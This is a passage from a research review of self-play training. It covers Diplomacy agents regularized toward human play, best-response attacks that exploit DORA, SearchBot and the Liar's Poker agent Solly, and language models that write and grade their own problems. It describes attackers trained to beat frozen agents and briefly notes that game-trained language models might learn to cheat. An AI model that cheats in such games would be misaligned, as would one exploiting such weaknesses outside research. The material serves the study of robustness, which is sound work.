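A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a network to imitate human players, and then changed what the agent tries to maximise to

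expected score − λ × D(π, τ).

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is the imitation network's policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)) over all actions a. It equals zero if the agent chooses exactly as the imitation network would, and it grows quickly when the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. Language model training often includes a penalty of the same form.

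If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ). Suppose people choose move A 99% of the time and move B 1% of the time, but B would earn 0.05 more in expected score. The agent plays B less than 2% of the time when λ is 0.1 and about 60% of the time when λ is 0.01. The agent can therefore depart from human habits when the benefit is clear, but it has no reason to adopt an arbitrary convention that is no better than the human one.

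The resulting agents, called Diplodocus, let λ vary between players. When planning a move, Diplodocus models some opponents as staying close to human habits and others as departing further from them to gain points. It then chooses its own move with a very small λ, so it can play strongly while still predicting humanlike play from its opponents.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents against a varied set of existing programs, and tested four of those agents against people. All the agents below used the same network design in training.

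| Agent | Role of human games in training | Score against other programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with a wider range of λ | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with consistently larger λ | 28% | 27% |

DNVI started from human play but trained without the penalty. It did only slightly better than DORA, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training continued. In AlphaStar, too, the penalty helped much more than the human start alone. In both games, agents gradually lost what they had learned from people during self-play unless their training included something to preserve it.

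The human tournament had 200 games and 62 participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by rating, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

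With 50 games per agent, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, and its cause is clear. DORA's training distribution lacked ordinary human play, and adding it largely solved the problem. The cause of KataGo's failures with rings is less certain. DORA's failure is also of a different kind, because it did poorly with people who were not trying to exploit it and did not even know which player it was.

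### Deliberate attacks on the Diplomacy agents

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues ran a best-response test on DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA was superhuman in this version, with a raw average score of 87% over 26 games against top players. An attacker trained against a frozen DORA won 90.5% of its games.

So a superhuman self-taught agent lost heavily to a specialised opponent outside Go too, but the parallel with the ring attack is loose. This attacker began as a copy of DORA's own networks, so it started out superhuman, whereas the ring attacker loses to amateurs. Diplomacy players also move simultaneously, so a good policy has to mix its choices unpredictably. An attacker facing a frozen policy can exploit any imbalance in that mix without keeping its own play balanced. The paper does not identify a type of position that DORA misjudged, or report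 whether a person could use the attack.

The natural next step would be to train the same kind of attacker against an agent that had learned from people. The closest attempt targeted SearchBot. According to Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), Gray's team trained a network to copy SearchBot, because SearchBot was slow, and then trained an attacker against the copy. They found SearchBot hard to exploit. This is mildly encouraging for agents built on human data, but SearchBot combined human-trained networks with search and did not go through self-play. The test also used the seven-player game, where a lone attacker can do less damage. Diplodocus's published scores come from games against opponents that had not trained to beat it.

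Human games may also fail to protect against attacks like the ring. They are a good source of ordinary play, which AlphaStar needed to discover useful strategies and Diplodocus needed to cooperate. But strong human players seldom build large rings either, so a network that imitates them sees few examples. In a position unlike any in its records, the imitation network can only extrapolate, so a penalty for straying from it pulls the agent towards a guess. Human players cope with rings because they know the rule for capturing stones, but a record of their moves may never show them applying it to a ring.

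AlphaGo would have been an interesting program to attack because it played Go, like KataGo, but learned from both human games and self-play. DeepMind had retired it by October 2017 and did not release the code, so outside researchers could not try.

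## Models that write and solve their own problems

In Go, the rules determine which positions can occur and who has won. A language model that writes its own exercises has no such rules unless its developers supply them. In these systems, a model called the proposer writes problems, and the solver, which is the same model or a second copy, answers them. Training rewards both roles. The grader may be a program that computes the correct answer or only a vote among the solver's attempts.

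### Absolute Zero: a program checks the answers

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues built around short Python programs, has an exact grader. Each exercise consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the exercise and has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

For the first two types of exercise, a round of training works like this:

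1. The model, as proposer, sees a few problems it wrote earlier and writes a new program and input, under instructions to make them different.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The model, now as solver, tries the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
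4. Correct answers earn the solver a reward. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Training updates the model on both roles together.

For program-writing exercises, the proposer takes a stored program and adds new inputs and a hint. The solver sees half of the resulting examples and must write a program that also works on the other half.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the reward is 0.875 for a problem it solves once and 0.125 for one it solves seven times. A problem it never solves gets no reward because the solver has no correct attempt to learn from.

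The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, so the variety of later problems came largely from what the model had learned in pretraining. Self-play raised the average mathematics score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 23.9 to 39.1, and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6. During training, the proposer was shown its earlier problems. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these with a fixed prompt in a test on a related model, the mathematics score fell by about five points.

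### R-Zero: the answers check each other

For many questions, no program can compute the right answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics questions without any outside check on the answers. They started with two copies of a base model, made one the proposer and the other the solver, and trained them in turn.

While the proposer trains, a frozen solver answers each of its questions ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the agreement p is the share of answers that match it. The proposer earns

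reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The formula is equal to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the reward peaks when half the answers agree.

The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. Only questions with three to seven matching answers go into the solver's training set. In training, the solver earns a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

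Agreement cannot distinguish between several very different situations, as the table shows. The rewards are those before the penalty for similar questions.

| The solver's ten answers | Agreement | Proposer's reward | Does the solver train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are correct | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Five are correct, and the others are five different mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| The question is ambiguous: five follow one reading, the others differ | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
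| Five make the same mistake, and the others differ | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| All ten make the same mistake | 1.0 | 0 | No |

The question of how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10 has two answers, 8 without the endpoints and 10 with them. If the solver answers 8 five times, 10 three times and 9 twice, the proposer earns the maximum reward, just as it would for a hard question with one clear answer. The solver then learns to answer 8. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, similarly objects that the reward measures the solver's uncertainty, which is an unreliable guide to whether a problem would teach the intended skill, in that case tool use.

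R-Zero improved its models at first. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, by roughly 6.5 points across seven mathematics benchmarks. But the labels became less reliable as training went on. When Huang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct after the first round and 63% after the third. Measured against Gemini's answers, the share fell from 71% to 49%.

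In the fourth round the 4B model's score dropped sharply. Wrong labels can't fully explain the drop, because a 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, whereas the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that models training only on their own output also lose variety or amplify their biases. When they used one model both to write and to solve the problems, its labels were less accurate from the start and its score peaked after a single round. They attribute this to overconfidence, which resembles the problem in Go of an opponent that shares the learner's misjudgements.

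### Why these loops can miss confident errors

The last two rows of the table suggest how R-Zero could create a blind spot. Suppose half of the solver's answers to some type of question contain the same mistake. The mistake becomes the label, and training rewards the solver for repeating it. If training succeeds, all ten answers soon contain the mistake. The question now looks easy, so the proposer gets no reward for it and the filter removes it from training, which leaves the solver confidently wrong.

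The first part of this sequence must be common, since more than a third of the labels were wrong by the third round. It is unknown whether this leads to lasting errors on a recognisable class of questions, because Huang and colleagues did not track individual mistakes through training.

Absolute Zero doesn't reward wrong answers, but its proposer gets a large reward for a problem that the solver fails seven times out of eight and nothing for one that the solver always fails. The proposer therefore has no incentive to find errors that the solver makes every time. AlphaStar's exploiters had the opposite incentive, because their reward increased with how often they beat the main agents.

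Ignoring problems the solver always fails is reasonable, since many of them are impossible or far too hard. But it makes the proposer in these loops a poor substitute for a best-response test, because an attacker would look for exactly the problems that earn the proposer no reward.

### How the problems stop varying

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that the variety of the proposer's problems stalls almost at once, although having to challenge an improving solver should in principle keep it producing new material. They ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B, with two changes. The proposer earned the smaller of p and 1 − p, and only if p was between 0.3 and 0.7. The solver earned a reward for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of the vote.

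Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. The prompt specified original competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but in the fifth round the 8B proposer wrote questions like this one: if a baker wants 60 cookies, and each batch fills five trays of 12, how many batches does she need?

This is a case of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs shrink to a few types although many others would earn a reward. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to the proposer settling on templates that reliably cause errors or disagreement. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's final questions had agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, since the rest would have earned no reward. The proposer seems to have become stuck on a few types of question that rarely earned the reward.

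Two of the measures that the researchers tracked stayed flat for all five rounds and so did not reveal the problem. One counts phrases that questions share, and the other counts questions that are far in meaning from all earlier ones, according to a language model's numerical representation of the text. R-Zero already penalises shared phrases, so the first was unlikely to reveal much. A third measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct types of question a collection contains. The estimate was 40 for the 8B proposer's first round and only 42 for all five rounds together.

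The proposed remedy, vocabulary dropout, stops the proposer from using a random part of its vocabulary. The ban covers 15% or 25% of tokens, excludes those needed for formatting, and changes with every batch, so the proposer cannot rely on one wording. With 25% of tokens banned, the 8B proposer wrote 57 types of question over five rounds, and 17.6% of its final questions fell in the useful range of agreement.

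The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero with the full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero with 15% of tokens banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero with 25% of tokens banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |

For the 8B model, the stronger ban added 4.4 points to a method that had gained almost nothing without it. About five-sixths of that improvement came from three competition tests with only 100 questions in total, and the score on a 500-question test fell slightly. For the 4B model, the lighter ban added one point and the stronger one lowered the score. Dineen and colleagues think the smaller model lacks the capacity to work around so many missing words.

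A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the questions themselves improved. The researchers took the final questions from the 8B runs whose answers a stronger model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions from the run with vocabulary dropout averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on the ordinary questions. Narrow coverage therefore measurably lowers at least average performance in this kind of self-play.

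### Variety that is only apparent

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, explain how R-Zero's questions can repeat despite its penalty for repetition. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer isn't penalized for reusing a question from an earlier round. It also compares only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if the same equations solve both.

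Li and colleagues measured the repetition by having GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84% as R-Zero's training continued. But R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over the same period, which on its own would suggest that the questions were becoming more varied.

Their remedy is to compare questions by solution method. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and the proposer receives a penalty if the program resembles others from the current batch or any earlier round. The solver also trains on some older questions so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, the share of questions that repeated earlier ones fell from 59% to 53%.

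The 4B solver now improved through all five rounds, reaching an average of 52.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Under ordinary R-Zero, it peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost exactly its starting score. The 8B solver declined much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed well above its starting score of 49.2.

Dineen and colleagues found the reverse pattern. After five rounds, the 4B model kept a gain of eight points and the 8B model kept a gain of half a point. The two teams rewarded the solver for matching different labels and tested it in different ways, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the results disagree, so nobody can yet say how much repetition harms models or which ones it harms most. The repetition itself is better established, since both teams found it with several measures.

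### The answers narrow as well

An exact grader does not prevent all of this. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained 3B and 7B coding models with Absolute Zero and tracked their entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell in both models during training, though it remained higher when they proposed problems than when they solved them.

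However, when the researchers sampled questions from different stages of training, the later ones were harder. Problems can therefore keep getting harder while entropy falls, and the slide towards trivial questions in Dineen and colleagues' experiments is not inevitable.

Chae and colleagues also gave the original model and the model trained by self-play the same number of attempts at each benchmark problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The self-play model solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original model was slightly ahead when both had many, though that lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mainly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find.

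If so, self-play will not repair a misunderstanding that affects all of the original model's answers. It might also make some existing errors more systematic. For example, a model might answer a certain type of problem correctly twice in ten attempts and make the same mistake in the other eight. If training includes that type of problem and an exact grader, the correct answers earn the reward and should become more common. If training never includes it, practice on other problems could still make the model favour its most likely answer, and it would then make the mistake every time. Chae and colleagues did not test this.

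### What the rules of a game provide

Dineen and colleagues attribute the proposer's collapse to a difference between games and language. The rules of a game define the legal moves and determine the result, so an opponent can remain challenging only by playing well. Ordinary language has no comparable rules to ensure that a question is difficult, so a proposer can earn its reward with questions that merely confuse the solver. Dineen and colleagues present vocabulary dropout as a substitute for the structure that rules provide in games.

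Grading is less reliable in R-Zero than in Go. A solver in R-Zero can earn a full reward for a wrong answer, whereas KataGo cannot win a game by wrongly judging its stones to be safe, because the rules of Go determine the result.

Rules do much less for variety. Large rings were always legal in Go, but they almost never appeared in KataGo's games. Absolute Zero's entropy fell even though its grader, Python, is nearly as strict as the rules of Go. Learners in games also need some way to keep exploring, and Dineen and colleagues mention that AlphaZero adds random noise in training for this purpose.

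Vocabulary dropout resembles that noise more than rules. It bans words without regard to their meaning and does not check answers. In the last round, 32% of the 8B proposer's stated answers were correct with dropout, compared with 38% under the full vocabulary. A language model that trains on its own problems needs a source of variety and, separately, a reliable grader.

### Removing the checks one at a time

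Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured what the checks contribute. They trained Qwen3-4B in a loop based on Absolute Zero, using only exercises in which the solver predicts a program's output. They varied three parts of the system:

- **The data gate**, a filter that decides which problems may enter training. When on, it admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output twice. When off, it admits every response that the system can read as a problem.
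- **The solver's reward**, which depends either on matching the true output or on agreeing with the solver's other answers.
- **The proposer's reward**, which rises as the solver's accuracy falls. The system measures that accuracy against either the true output or the output that the proposer claims.

Python is awkward for such an experiment because the model already learned it in pretraining and a Python program can give different outputs on different runs. The researchers therefore built a matching task in an artificial language with 15 operators, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers. Each expression uses up to two whole-number variables and always produces the same whole number for a given input.

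The table shows the share of correct answers in all seven configurations, with the starting accuracy at the bottom.

| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
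| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it collapsed to below 1%. The choice of reward made little difference. A reward based purely on agreement worked surprisingly well with the gate, given that the gate doesn't check the solver's answers. This is probably because when a problem has one definite answer, the solver's most common answer is right often enough to be worth learning from.

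### When sixteen answers share an error

The agreement reward explains two of the four collapses. The solver answers each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that match it. Suppose ten answers give the same wrong output and six give the correct one. Each wrong answer then gets a reward of 10/16, and each correct answer gets 6/16.

Training then compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which is about 0.53 here. The wrong answers earn more than the average, so they become more likely. If this continues until all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, each earns the full reward of 1. Every reward then equals the average, so the reward no longer changes the solver. In the Python runs that combined this reward with an open gate, the solver reached such a state within about 200 steps, with its reward close to the maximum and its accuracy close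 to zero.

A reward for the true output would have favoured the six correct answers. But it would have to be applied early, because once all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn zero and the reward again favours none of them. This matches Chae and colleagues' finding that self-play improves on solutions the model can already reach.

The Python runs that rewarded the true output collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python stored some items. Such a program has several possible outputs, so even a perfect solver could not reliably predict the recorded one.

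The artificial language rules out such programs, so its results can distinguish between the two explanations. Without a gate, runs that rewarded the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, while runs that rewarded agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.18, a drop far too large to be chance. Agreement on shared errors is therefore a problem that does not depend on the quirks of Python or on what the model learned about it in pretraining. The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points with the gate on are less certain, because the test had only 150 problems.

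When the gate was off and the solver's reward depended on agreement, using the true output in the proposer's reward did not help, and on Python it made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches agreement sooner. If agreement is not checked against the true output, clearer problems make the solver converge faster on wrong answers.

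### A failure that an average score hid

Pu and colleagues then opened the gate in steps, admitting a fixed share of the programs that would normally fail its test. These runs based the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's on claimed outputs. With 5% of the bad programs admitted, the solver's reward began to drift away from its accuracy in training, but its test accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.674 with the gate closed to 0.668. With 20% admitted, test accuracy was still 0.651.

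With 40% admitted, accuracy on the task the solver was practising fell to 0.004. But a mixed score, which also covered other, easier tasks, was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Anyone who watched only the mixed score would have missed that the model had lost the skill it was training.

The exact thresholds are less reliable than this contrast. In another run, the researchers kept the gate closed for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of bad programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed closed. They conclude that opening the gate is harmful even after a stable start. But admitting 5% from the beginning did almost no harm, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

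The closed gate kept bad problems out of the training pool, but it could not make the proposer write new ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified for the pool. In the run that used true outputs throughout, new problems drove learning for about 160 steps and stored ones for another 280, and then progress stopped. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

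### From a failed training run to a blind spot

None of these failures is yet a blind spot like KataGo's, which is a hidden weakness in a strong system. A solver that gets fewer than 1% of its problems right is weak at its own task, and any developer who tested it on that task would discard it. A narrow set of exercises shows what the solver practised but is little evidence of what it gets wrong, since the solver might handle unpractised problems as well as it did before self-play.

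The run with the 40% leak comes closest to such a blind spot, because an average score hid a nearly total failure. But the model was weak overall, and it failed across the entire task it was training on rather than on one recognisable kind of problem.

However, Pu and colleagues provide better evidence about cause than any available for Go. Their runs started from the same model and differed only in the gate and the rewards, so the changes in the training loop must have caused the collapse. Researchers understand several causes of failure in this kind of self-play, but they have not shown that any of them leaves a lasting weakness in an otherwise strong model.

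There is one small hint of lost ability on questions that people find easy. Dineen and colleagues tested the 8B solver from their best run on four subjects outside mathematics. It beat ordinary R-Zero on three, but on WinoGrande, a fixed test that asks which of two things a word in a sentence refers to, it scored 64.6, below both the untrained model (66.1) and ordinary R-Zero (69.1). The 1.5-point drop from the untrained model could easily be noise, and it doesn't identify any type of sentence on which the solver reliably fails.

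The main experiments in these six studies of language models measure solvers on fixed benchmarks or on the proposers' own questions. To settle whether self-play causes blind spots, an experiment would have to alter problems to expose a weakness, or train an attacker against the finished solver, and then give the same problems to the model from before self-play. None of the main experiments does this. They also use models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might be more resistant, since the decline in R-Zero began later as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

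Predicting the output of Python programs would suit such a test, because computing the correct answer takes very little work. The attacker could be a new proposer that writes programs short enough for a person to work through by hand. It would need the highest reward for programs that the finished solver fails every time, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for those. Giving the same programs to the original model, and to one trained on human-written problems, would then show whether self-play caused the failures.

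## Language models that play games against themselves

Games with fixed rules avoid R-Zero's grading problem because the rules determine the winner. Language models that play such games against copies of themselves are therefore the closest counterpart to KataGo, although the games they have played so far are much simpler than Go.

### How SPIRAL works

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a single round of betting follows.

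One model plays both sides:

1. A prompt shows the model the current state of the game and which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. A program extracts the move and updates the game.
3. The same model, with a prompt for the other player, replies.
4. At the end, the winner's side earns 1 and the loser's side −1, or both earn 0 for a draw. Nothing earns a reward before then.
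5. Training makes the winner's responses more likely, reasoning included, and the loser's less likely.

The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. In tic-tac-toe, for example, moving first is an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1 and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side.

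Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. Exact rules alone therefore did not keep training stable.

### From games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether playing games improves reasoning elsewhere. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. They compared SPIRAL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores.

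| Model | Before training | Imitating 25,000 games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

On the six mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model's average rose from 32.4 to 42.9, although it had practised no mathematics. Training on poker alone produced most of the overall gain, raising the 4B model's overall score to 43.4. But the two models at the bottom of the table, which had already been post-trained, gained only one or two points. Self-play may therefore work partly by bringing out abilities that other kinds of post-training also bring out.

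To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These similarities suggest that the model learned the habits from games but do not establish it, because its pretraining text also contains plenty of such reasoning.

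### What the comparison with fixed opponents shows

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, worked at first but then levelled off, and it improved the benchmark scores less than self-play did.

The win rate of the model trained against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384 in games against Gemini. The self-play model always won between 50% and 53% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini was exploiting a static opponent, while self-play kept the opponent challenging.

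Those win rates are weaker evidence than they seem. A learner that cycles slowly through the same few strategies could also win about half its games against a recent copy. Training against a frozen Gemini has the form of a best-response test on Gemini, but a win rate of 62.5% might reflect either a specific weakness or simply better play. It is also far below the 97% that an adversary achieved against KataGo.

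Scores against one fixed opponent can also hide large differences between models. Liu and colleagues trained three more models, each on a single game, and tested them on Pig Dice, a dice game that none of them had practised. All three won about 98% of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, but when they played one another, the model trained on negotiation won only 1.1% of its games.

The SPIRAL models also don't meet the "otherwise strong" part of the definition of a blind spot. The 4B model trained on all three games beat Gemini-2.0-Flash in 54% of tic-tac-toe games, 54% of poker games and only 33% of negotiations. An attacker that beat this model would not necessarily have found a surprising weakness.

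### An earlier game made of conversation

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) introduced Adversarial Taboo, a game closer to ordinary language. The attacker sees a secret word, such as "banana", and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word and has one guess, which wins the game if correct and loses it if wrong. A program can decide the winner by checking for the word.

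Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used this game to train two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. The models could not reliably follow the rules at first, so they began by imitating games GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then went through three rounds of self-play. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played both roles, and the model then trained on the winners' moves.

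The secret words came from a list of the 50,000 most common English words. Because the developers set the range of topics instead of leaving it to the models, the training distribution can narrow only so far. The models could still settle on a few ways of playing, whatever the word.

LLaMA's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. A comparison model that received extra instruction data instead of self-play reached 51.2, so self-play probably added a little over one point.

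Cheng and colleagues also found that the models won more games against GPT-4 after each round. But they left out games in which a player broke the rules, so these win rates would not measure whether an opponent could push the model into illegal play. They warn that they did not establish whether the models had learned to bluff or cheat.

### Which opponent to train against

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) compares practice opponents. In its method, SCO-PAL, a language model plays many games against a chosen opponent. The method then rates each move by how often the player who made it in that situation went on to win. The model learns to imitate moves that won more than half the time, and then to prefer them to the others.

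The researchers trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games, including Connect Four, Kuhn poker and Nim, a game of taking matches from piles. The model practiced against a copy of itself, a player that moved at random, and a search program at six levels of strength. Before training, it won 57% of games against the random player, 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest.

One-sided matches produced less varied moves, and against strong opponents few of the model's moves were good. Games against a copy of the model gave the most even mix of good and bad moves, and training on them gave the best results. Duplicating moves from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play made the model worse. This suggests that self-play helped because its data was more varied, not just because there was more of it.

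After self-play, the model's win rate rose from 28% to 55% against GPT-4, and from 32% to 50% on average against four test opponents. Against the strongest search program, however, it won only 11% of games and lost every game of Connect Four and Nim.

After training, the model won only 35 of 100 games of Kuhn poker against random moves, compared with 39% before. Win rates are a crude measure in poker because some pots are larger than others, but a model that usually loses to random moves in a game it has practised is not a strong player. Repeating the whole procedure helped at first, but performance dipped in the third round, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting that may have narrowed the model's strategies.

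### The missing best-response test

SPIRAL, the Taboo experiment and SCO-PAL measure play mainly against existing opponents. None of their main experiments includes a best-response test on the finished language model.

Zhang and colleagues come closest by reporting regret, a measure of how much better a player could have done by choosing differently. Self-play reduced it from 0.056 to 0.038 in Nim and from 0.066 to 0.047 in tic-tac-toe. They do not explain how they calculated these figures, so it is unclear how well an opponent trained to beat the model would have done.

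Researchers should be able to measure exactly how exploitable a model is in the smallest games. A single hand of Kuhn poker has only 12 decision situations, and tic-tac-toe has a few thousand positions. Researchers could sample the model's moves in each and calculate the best counter-strategy without training an attacker. Doing this before and after self-play would show whether self-play had made the model more or less exploitable.

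### A best-response test in Liar's Poker

The nearest published test used a small neural network, not a language model. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Solly learned by self-play, using a version of the equilibrium method that earlier researchers had applied to Stratego.

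Each player holds three hidden digits, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. A bid of "four 2s" claims that the players hold at least four 2s between them. The others can raise the bid or challenge it. If all the others challenge, the bidder may make one higher bid or let the players count. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct, and otherwise loses one unit to each.

For the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues froze versions of Solly from different stages of training. They trained new attackers, each with three hidden layers of just 64 units, to play against two copies of a frozen Solly. Each attacker trained for a million steps in one position in the bidding order.

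The attackers earned about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps. They earned about 0.25 against the versions trained longest. This was still an advantage, because a third copy of Solly in the attacker's place would average zero across the three positions.

An attacker also won the two-player game, averaging 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. Expert human players won 4 units per 100 hands from Solly, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was 10, so the match was too short to show which side was stronger.

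These results show that longer self-play made Solly harder to exploit for an attacker with a fixed budget, but that a small network could still find a profitable strategy against it after it had trained on billions of hands. A small network is enough because its target never changes.

But the attackers' winnings are only a lower bound on Solly's exploitability. Dewey and colleagues tried an attacker with hidden layers four times as large and found no improvement, so network size was probably not the limit. A longer search or a different way of exploring might still find a better attacker. The attack on KataGo, for example, depended on playing against weaker versions of KataGo first.

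It is also unclear whether Solly has a blind spot or just many small imperfections. One result hints at a pattern. When Solly held three matching digits, the strongest type of hand, it won 90% of rounds against OpenAI's o3 model but only 70% against the attacker. Dewey and colleagues do not describe a strategy that a person could learn and repeat, like the ring attack Pelrine used.

The same kind of attacker could be tried on a language model that plays Liar's Poker, though each game would take much more compute. Because the attacker would only choose among legal moves, it could not be used to look for weaknesses in a negotiation or in Adversarial Taboo, where an attacker's choice of words matters.

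### Practice opponents and outside opponents

SPIRAL and SCO-PAL both favour self-play over fixed opponents. In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), the result depends on the final opponent. The agents are small neural networks that play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands in which a player who draws the exploding card without a defence loses. Language models appear only as outside opponents.

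The agents trained in a league of fixed opponents and earlier copies of themselves, with matchmaking based on AlphaStar's. The fixed opponents included a rule-based program and agents trained with other algorithms. Two of the training recipes differed only in that one required fixed opponents to be chosen at least 40% of the time, while the other had no minimum.

The table compares the best agents from these recipes with those from the recipe that did best in the final tournament. That recipe also used different teachers and fixed opponents, which could partly explain any difference in results.

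| Training recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against random play | Average rank among 20 trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 14.8% | 89.7% | 14.0 |
| Minimum share of fixed opponents | 7.3% | 93.9% | 17.7 |
| Tournament leader, no minimum | 11.6% | 89.6% | 5.4 |

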